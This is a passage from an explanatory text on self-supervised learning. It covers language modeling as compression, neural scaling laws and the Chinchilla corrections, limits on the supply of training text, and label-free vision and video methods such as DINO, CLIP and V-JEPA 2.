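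| Word | Probability | Remaining stretch | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 |
| eat | 1/2 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1 |
| grass | 1/2 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 1 |

In binary, every number in the last stretch begins 0.1001, so the file needs only the four bits 1001. The receiver uses the same model to divide the line in the same way and read off the words. With a worse model that gave each word a probability of 1/8, the file would need nine bits.

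*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this method to turn language models into compressors and tested them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. One of the models was Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
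|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images and speech more than the programs specialised for them did. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.) But the receiver also needs a copy of the model to decompress the file. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and counting them makes the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original.

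Chinchilla may have seen some of this Wikipedia text in training. Greene avoided this problem by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models were released. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The program zstd reduced this to 2.47, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80 and a model with 14 billion parameters to 0.60. Here too the models are far bigger than the text. Greene estimates that, counting its own size, the smallest model would beat zstd only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes.

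There is a way to avoid sending the parameters, which *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) sets out as an algorithm:

1. The sender and the receiver start identical untrained networks.
2. The sender encodes the next batch of text using the network's current predictions.
3. The receiver decodes the batch with the other copy.
4. Both train on that batch, so their networks stay identical, and they move on to the next one.

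The file contains the training program and the encoded batches, so its size depends on the loss throughout training. If a network encodes three batches of 1,000 tokens at 10, 6 and 4 bits per token, the batches take up 20,000 bits in total. A network that learns faster produces a smaller file, however many parameters it has.

### Does compression find everything useful?

In 2015 Sutskever could not say what one wants from unsupervised learning. In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he proposed an answer based on compression. Suppose X is a large body of unlabelled data and Y is a set of examples from a later task. If X alone compresses to 1,000 bits and Y alone to 200, but the two together compress to 1,080, then the compressor has saved 120 bits by using structure that they share. A compressor that failed to use some of this structure would produce a larger file than necessary,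 so the best possible compressor uses everything in X that could help with Y.

The best possible compressor would find the shortest program that prints both X and Y, but finding that program is uncomputable, as is Solomonoff's predictor. Sutskever regards training a large neural network as a practical search for such a program. The argument gives a good reason to expect that unlabelled data can help with later tasks, but it doesn't establish how good a real compressor has to be.

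Better compression of one kind of data does not always carry over to another. The small transformer in the table above compressed Wikipedia about twice as well as gzip but more than doubled the size of the images. An even smaller one, with 200,000 parameters, was worse on Wikipedia (30.9 per cent) and slightly better on images (194.0 per cent). Chinchilla's better compression did carry over, but it had far more parameters and far more varied training text than the small transformers, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

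Among large language models, the link between compression and ability is much closer. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well models compress text. This is a correlation, and models that compress better have usually also had more compute and data. Developers still find it useful. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's team judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on private text kept out of training, because public test questions often leak into the training data.

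A model may also fail to use what it has learned. GPT-3 failed the test of word meanings, even though it predicted text very well and huge amounts of text show how words change meaning with context.

### Did people supply the labels after all?

GPT-3's pretraining was unsupervised by the usual definition, because nobody marked the right answers. Radford and colleagues used the word "unsupervised" in the title of their GPT-2 paper, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* says GPT-3's abilities come from raw data. The essay also refers to LeCun's cake comparison, saying that the layers "are finally rising".

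The objection is that the text already contained many labels written by people. Unlike a photograph of a zebra, a web page about zebras contains the word "zebra". The web is also full of questions with answers, sentences with translations and articles with summaries. These are effectively labelled examples, and GPT-2's designers were counting on them. But they had tried to remove text in other languages, and Brown and colleagues note that GPT-2 could still translate a little between French and English after training on only 10 megabytes of leftover French.

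People also chose the training text. Reddit users' votes determined which web pages GPT-2 was trained on. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled its curated collections, and used it to filter the rest of the web. Training then used each Wikipedia page 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered web pages. The few-shot prompts also contain labelled examples, though only a handful.

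Still, most of the answers to the test questions were not in the training text. On three reading tests, more than 90 per cent of the items overlapped with the training text, but only the passage overlapped in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, so GPT-3 had to answer by applying what it had learned from other questions.

Next-token prediction removed the practical obstacle of labelling data for each task. But it did not show that a machine can learn about the world from raw observation, because the people who wrote the training text had already picked out what mattered and put it into words.

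### What changed between 2012 and 2020

AlexNet's two gaming GPUs could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³, about 200,000 times as many. Faster chips explain only part of this increase, because developers also used more chips and spent more money. A single chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed 100 years to train GPT-3, so OpenAI used a large cluster that Microsoft provided.

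The training data also grew. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, then added books and Wikipedia. The resulting dataset was too large for any group of people to label by hand.

The main new method was the transformer, which suited GPUs. Predicting the next word was an old idea, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had connected prediction with compression by 1948. Using a prompt instead of a separate stage of training on labelled data was new for systems this general. The method changed a lot between 2017 and 2019 but hardly at all between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so most of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 came from roughly a hundred times as much compute and much more text.

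Even so, Brown and colleagues expected prediction alone to reach a limit. The loss weights every token equally, whether it is a comma or the answer to a question, and a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as continue text. They suggested learning from human judgements, adding reinforcement learning, and training on both images and words.

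## From 2020: scaling laws and the supply of data

OpenAI had good reason to expect that GPT-3 would predict text better than GPT-2. A few months before the GPT-3 paper, its researchers had fitted formulas to the losses of many smaller models and found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew. Researchers can use these scaling laws to estimate how much additional compute will reduce the loss, and how much of that reduction depends on also having more data.

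### Power laws in four fields

The first large study of this kind came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same datasets, using about 50 years of GPU time in total. They let the networks grow along with the data. In all four fields they tried, the error followed a power law:

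error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, a depends on the task and the method, and b sets how quickly the error falls. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−b).

| Task | b | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 0.309 | Error falls by 51% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | Error falls by 50% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | Error falls by 26% |
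| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | Loss falls by 14% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1, so all these networks learned more slowly than expected. Next-word prediction improved the most slowly. Halving its loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text, which is feasible only because text needs no labels.

Better methods lowered the whole curve but left b almost unchanged. For example, a different version of gradient descent cut the loss of a model that predicts characters by about 5 per cent at every amount of data. Without that change, the model would have needed about 1.7 times as much text to achieve the same reduction. Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, partly because some labels are wrong, but they had not seen this happen on a real task.

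### Size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters (N), and they trained them on up to 23 billion tokens of web text (D). They fitted one law for each ingredient, assuming that the others were plentiful:

- loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
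- loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third law, C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents imply that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 per cent, and that ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowers it by 11 per cent. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of that of a network with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

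To estimate training compute, Kaplan and colleagues used the rule

C = 6 × N × D

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, are used to compute the prediction, and the other four are used to compute the slopes. The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, which is a small share of the total unless the input is very long. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

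Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to work out how to spend a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times as big and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. They also saw that the laws would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for so little text, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then.

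### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice wasted compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the disagreement partly to the step size, which normally shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had shrunk it on the same schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

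Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training one large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla also took less compute to run.

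Their formula for the loss has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part that no model can remove. If a story begins "The zebra's name was", even a perfect predictor cannot reliably predict which name the writer chose. The second part comes from the model's limited number of parameters and shrinks as the model grows. The third comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as its researchers later confirmed. The corrected formula is

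loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The best way to use a fixed amount of compute is to balance the last two parts, so that 1 per cent more parameters would help as much as 1 per cent more text. Chinchilla was close to this balance. For Gopher, 1 per cent more text would have helped nearly three times as much as 1 per cent more parameters. The balance is at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-to-1 rule only minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. Companies often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

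### What ten times more compute buys

The table applies the corrected formula to a model of Chinchilla's size. It divides the extra compute equally between parameters and text when data can grow, and puts it all into a bigger model, trained on a single pass through the same text, when data are fixed.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size part | Data part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
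| 10 times the compute, more data | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| 10 times the compute, same data | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 times the compute, more data | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 times the compute, same data | 70 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.007 | 0.075 | 1.90 |

For the first tenfold increase in computing power, adding data makes little difference. The removable part of the loss falls by 34 per cent if the data grow and by 29 per cent if they stay fixed. After a thousandfold increase, it falls by 71 per cent with more data and by 47 per cent without. With the data fixed, even an infinitely large model could not reduce the loss below 1.89.

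Changes in loss this small can accompany noticeable differences in performance. The same formula puts Gopher's loss only about 0.03 above Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about twice that 0.03 gap. The rows for a thousandfold increase are much less reliable, because the largest model used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters.

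### The scaling hypothesis, weak and strong

A lower loss matters to this question only if it brings more general abilities. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it does. On this view, intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to enough varied experience, at a scale nobody could yet reach. Branwen had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3, at 175 billion, showed no sign of this.

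Branwen argues that networks rely on shortcuts and memorised answers until harder, more varied data force them to find general rules, as with the sums in GPT-3's training text. In one set of video game experiments, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that error on new data falls as a power law as compute increases, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that an experiment could refute the weak version, for instance by showing that the error stops falling, but that this version would hardly matter if error had no connection with ability. They argue that the strong version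 matters a great deal, but that no result could count against it because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

Their criticism is fair, but researchers could make the strong version testable by naming an ability and the loss at which it should appear, then training the model and checking. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review evidence that makes this look partly feasible. Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But researchers often cannot tell in advance what those abilities will be, and in an earlier study by Lourie and colleagues, as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

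The weak version has good support, though it holds only for carefully tuned models. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many settings, such as the step size. They could see no scaling law when they kept the best of only 4 settings for each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

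The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton had made a historical case for relying on compute in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise it, researchers spent seventy years building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This often worked for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook it once computers were fast enough. In vision, for example, AlexNet beat Google's much larger network in 2012 partly because it had more knowledge about pictures built in, but transformers later did well with less built-in knowledge.

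Sutton disagreed with the many people who took language models as the best example yet of his "bitter lesson". In a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models get their abilities from the human knowledge in huge amounts of text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The objection seems right about where the knowledge comes from. In practice, this means a model that learns from human text is limited to what people have written, whereas a Go program can use more compute to generate more data by playing against itself.

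### How much text there is

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, though they thought the stock could be a third as large or three times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues had projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, which is most of the estimated 300 trillion.

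The stock of text also grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3 per cent while pretraining compute quadruples. Under the 20-to-1 rule, four times the compute requires twice the text. After five years at these rates, developers would need 32 times as much text, but the stock would have grown by only 16 per cent.

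They can also use the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that beyond this point each extra repetition is worth less. To account for this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an "effective" number that levels off as repetitions increase.

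### Fixed data and unlimited compute

The study by Kim and colleagues is the closest test of the strict claim that hardware alone is enough. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, and asked how low the loss on other text from the same source could go with unlimited compute.

Kim and colleagues started with the standard method of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both steps helped at first but then made the results worse, because the models began to memorise the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had adjusted the number of repetitions for each. The lowest loss they could reach was 3.75. With the method and data fixed, more compute stopped helping, as had happened with the Stanford group's enlarged network in 2013.

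Then they changed the method in two ways. The first change was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best strength for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The second change was to train several models separately on the same text, each with a different random start, and average their predictions. Separately trained models probably pick up different patterns, so the average uses more of what is in the text.

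| Method, using 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | How they got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many averaged models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many averaged models, each infinitely large | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The improvement lowered perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, from about 43 to 24. The best models also scored 9 per cent better on three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning that Kim and colleagues had not looked at while developing the method.

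Most of the figures in the table are extrapolations from only four model sizes and averages of up to five models. But the measured results already show most of the gain. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters did better than the limit for a single model, and averaging five models of 1.4 billion had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. Those five models took roughly 10,000 times the compute that the 20-to-1 rule would assign to 200 million tokens, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

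It is less certain that the gain would hold at the scale of commercial models. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar ratios, but large models now train on thousands of times more. They also used the approach to train an existing model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Part of that gain came from better training settings, not from extra compute.

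Xu and colleagues confirmed the importance of weight decay in a follow-up with 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, tuning weight decay together with the step size and the number of repetitions cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Training the model on extra copies of the text with some words hidden helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

They also showed that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when the amount of text is fixed and the model trains on it repeatedly. The formula adds the error from having a small model to the error from having little text, so it implies that a shortage of text raises every model's error by the same amount. In their experiments the shortage hurt large models more, since a small model cannot absorb all the text even when there is plenty. A shortage of data is therefore most harmful to the companies with the most compute.

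Compute can replace some data, but not all of it, and only with methods designed for the purpose. The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted suggest that all of their methods would reach a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited text. With 200 million tokens, they estimated a loss of 3.17 even with infinite compute.

### A shortfall of five orders of magnitude

The best-known warning about data came from *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay written as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic says that good text will run out within a year. The Skeptic also makes a rough extrapolation that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ training operations, and therefore 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist, a gap too large for small improvements in efficiency to close.

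The size of the gap depends on what counts as usable text. Under the 20-to-1 rule, 10³⁵ operations require about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so the Skeptic must have assumed that about 6 trillion were available. That figure was too low, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them generated by other models. With Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion, the shortfall is about 2,000-fold, or about 500-fold if all of that text is used four times. The Skeptic was still right that human text could not support training on that scale.

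The mistake was to assume that a useful system needed 10³⁵ operations. Language models can now write scientific papers, and developers trained them with less than a millionth of that number. To do this, developers improved their methods and moved much of the training to reinforcement learning and model-generated text. The Skeptic had doubted that either would work, noting that nobody had yet shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities. Patel was more hopeful. He gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to general AI by 2040, but he thought language models would be in serious trouble if learning from self-generated data failed.

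## From 2020: learning without labels from images, video and robots

If human text is running short, pictures and video are an obvious source of more data, because cameras produce them constantly, mostly without labels. But next-word prediction does not transfer directly to them, because pictures have no fixed vocabulary and a single pixel, unlike a word, means almost nothing. Researchers needed other training tasks, and from about 2020 three of them worked well enough to compete with training on labelled data.

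### Three ways to learn from unlabelled pictures

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a version called SimCLR:

1. Make two altered copies of every picture in a batch, for example by cropping them and changing the colours.
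2. Run each copy through the same network, which turns it into a row of numbers.
3. Adjust the network so that copies of the same picture get similar numbers and copies of different pictures get different ones.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss for each copy, which *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) sets out, is

−ln(e^(similarity to its partner) / sum of e^(similarity) over its partner and the copies of other pictures)

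Suppose one copy of a zebra photograph has a similarity of 3 to its partner, 1 to a horse and 0 to an otter. The fraction is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 1), or 84 per cent, so the loss is 0.17. Predicting the next word uses the same calculation, with the correct word in place of the partner and the vocabulary in place of the batch. The method still relies on human judgement, because people choose the alterations. Changing the colours teaches the network that colour matters little, which would make it worse at telling apart two species of frog that differ mainly in colour.

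The second method, from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), cuts each picture into square patches and hides 75 per cent of them. A large network processes only the visible patches, and a small one then reconstructs the missing pixels. With so much hidden, the network can't do well just by continuing the colours next to each gap. Skipping the hidden patches also made training at least three times faster.

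The third method, self-distillation, trains one network to match another. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, called their version DINO. *DinoTwins* (2025) describes how it works. A "student" and a "teacher" network receive different altered copies of a picture, and each divides a total of 1 among a set of categories that nobody has named. Training adjusts the student to reduce

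−sum over categories of (teacher's share × ln(student's share))

The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's, so they are a running average of the student's past parameters. The two networks' outputs would match perfectly if both networks produced the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this partly by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that no category dominates.

On ImageNet, SimCLR reached 76.5 per cent accuracy and DINO 80.1 per cent when researchers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier with labels. The masked method reached 87.8 per cent, but only after researchers fine-tuned the whole network with labels. SimCLR's result equalled that of a standard network trained entirely with labels, though SimCLR's network was four times as wide. With labels for 1 per cent of the photographs, SimCLR included the right answer in its top five guesses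 85.8 per cent of the time, which beat AlexNet.

DINO's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture the network draws on most, also roughly outlined the objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) gives their overlap with the true outlines as 45.9 out of 100, against 27.3 for a transformer trained with labels on the same pictures. The labelled training probably did worse because a network can learn to answer "zebra" without working out where the zebra ends.

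### Captions and transcripts as cheap labels

OpenAI instead used labels that people had already written. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP uses contrastive learning, but it matches pictures with their captions. One network turns pictures into numbers and another does the same for text.

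Captions were plentiful, and they also let CLIP name what was in a picture. To sort the zoo's photographs, a keeper could type "a photo of an okapi" and "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP would pick the closer description for each picture without needing any labelled photographs from the zoo. CLIP also handled unusual pictures much better than networks that were trained on ImageNet's labels and matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

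OpenAI did the same for speech with Whisper, which trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, or about 78 years of sound. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that many transcripts were imperfect, but the variety of recordings made Whisper robust to noise and accents. Without further training, it was often competitive with systems fine-tuned for a particular test. OpenAI's paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), thanks "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data" in its acknowledgments.

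### The same pictures with and without captions

CLIP-style networks became the usual way for chatbots to process pictures, because label-free networks did worse at answering questions about them, especially when the pictures contained text or charts. The captions might have been the reason, but the label-free networks had also trained on fewer and less varied pictures. To separate the two explanations, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of network, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on the same 2 billion web pictures. The CLIP networks also used the captions, while the label-free networks, trained with the second version of DINO, used only the pictures. They then froze each network, connected it to the same language model, and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions.

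CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the label-free network's average score kept rising and was higher than CLIP's from 5 billion parameters onward. When Fan and colleagues trained label-free networks of 1 to 3 billion parameters on ImageNet alone, the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. So the strict claim that compute is enough failed when the training data was ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, but it held, over the range tested, when the data was 2 billion varied images.

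The choice of pictures mattered as much as size. In the next experiment, every network had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion pictures, counting repeats when the collection was smaller.

| Training pictures | Average score | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Label-free, all pictures | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Label-free, only those containing text (50.3% of the total) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
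| Label-free, only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

With the same compute and algorithm, selecting the pictures added 13.6 points on text and charts. But the program that selected them had learned from pictures paired with text, so human language still had an indirect influence.

### When longer training made the network worse

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 6.7 billion parameters that Meta trained without labels. The researchers started with about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, grouped similar ones automatically and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.7 billion. They then added pictures resembling those in existing research collections, and some of the collections themselves. In a shorter trial, training on this mixture instead of the raw pictures, for the same number of steps, raised accuracy at naming plant and animal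 species from 70.1 to 87.0 per cent.

The table compares DINOv3 with two of the best networks trained on captions, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. All three were frozen during these tests.

| Test | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 89.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Overlap with true outlines of objects and surfaces | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
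| Following objects through a video | 83.3 | 62.9 | 49.8 |

DINOv3 was much larger than the other two, but a version with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate it, also did better than caption-trained networks of the same size. It beat them by more than 11 points on outlines and equalled them on a corrected version of ImageNet. Captions seem to help little with the exact position of things, which people rarely describe.

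Getting there took more than compute. As training continued, the network kept improving at classifying whole pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking out objects, and eventually fell below its early level. The numbers for each patch were becoming more like the summary of the whole picture. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a method called Gram anchoring, which adds a penalty to the loss:

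sum over all pairs of patches of (similarity now − similarity in an earlier version of the network)²

The numbers for each patch can still change, as long as patches that resembled each other before still do. This raised the overlap score from 50.3 to 55.7, with almost no loss on ImageNet.

Researchers are still changing the method. *CODI* (2026) used a different loss and beat Gram anchoring by 1.2 points in a small network, and by 2.9 points when training from the start. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that what Gram anchoring improves depends on the network's size and on which earlier network serves as the reference.

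### Predicting video without drawing it

To avoid blurred predictions, LeCun proposed predicting an abstract description instead of pixels. In a video of a zebra walking through a field, the zebra's path is fairly predictable, but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. A network that predicts pixels spends much of its capacity on such details, as the older autoencoders did. An abstract description can leave out whatever is unpredictable. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

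In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested the idea on more than a million hours of video. An encoder network turns the visible parts of a clip into rows of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. The loss is the average absolute difference between these predictions and the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the whole clip. Like DINO's teacher, the slow copy is meant to stop the encoder from giving every clip the same numbers.

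Scale helped V-JEPA 2 moderately. Moving from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point to its average on six recognition tests, and tripling the parameters to a billion added 1.5. In a separate comparison, replacing raw YouTube videos with a curated selection added 1.4 points. V-JEPA 2 recognised movements in short clips with 77.3 per cent accuracy, while the best other model tested in the same way scored 69.7. On ImageNet it scored lower than the networks trained with captions.

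To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, together with the arm's recorded positions. The recordings had no labels for the task or for success. The robot then works as follows:

1. It receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup held in the gripper, and turns it into numbers.
2. The predictor estimates the numbers that would follow from each of several hundred possible movements.
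3. The program keeps the movements whose results are closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times.
4. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table compares average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory with those of Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

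| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In one laboratory the team also tried Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had trained further on the robot recordings. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never picked up and placed an object successfully. This supports LeCun's point about wasted effort, though it was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and better tuning might have helped. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked well, and by supplying pictures of two intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks.

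### What video generators learned anyway

By 2025, video generators had largely solved the blur problem in another way, by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Different noise leads to a different video, so the zebra can step left in one video and right in the next, and the network doesn't have to average the two.

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a video generator had become a general vision system, as language models had become general text systems. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and checked whether the resulting video solved a task that nobody had trained the model to do. For example, they asked it to turn the background white and line up all the animals in a row. With ten attempts per picture, Veo 3 produced the right number of animals up to 93 per cent of the time,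 while Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier, did about as well as chance. On small mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2.

Veo 3 was still weaker than specialised programs. It scored 0.77 at finding edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than guessing. A language model also rewrites Veo's instructions, and that model probably solved some tasks itself, such as sudoku. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

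These results weaken the stronger form of LeCun's argument, that pixel prediction is a dead end. Fan and colleagues had similar evidence from still pictures. Networks that fill in hidden pixels also improved when enlarged, and they were better than the DINO-style networks at questions about text and charts, though worse at the rest. Reading small print may depend on detail that an abstract description leaves out. The argument about how much computation pixel prediction takes looks sounder, at least for a robot that has to compare hundreds of possible movements. Veo does not learn without language, however, because it has to connect written instructions with what it shows.

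### Reaching goals without rewards

An agent can also produce its own data by acting. LeCun compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake because rewards carry so little information. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with contrastive learning instead of rewards. The robots moved around and recorded what happened. One network turned each situation and action into numbers, and another did the same for possible goals. Training made an action's numbers similar to those of a situation the robot later reached in the same run, and different from those of situations in other runs. A third network learned to choose actions whose numbers were close to those of the goal it was given.

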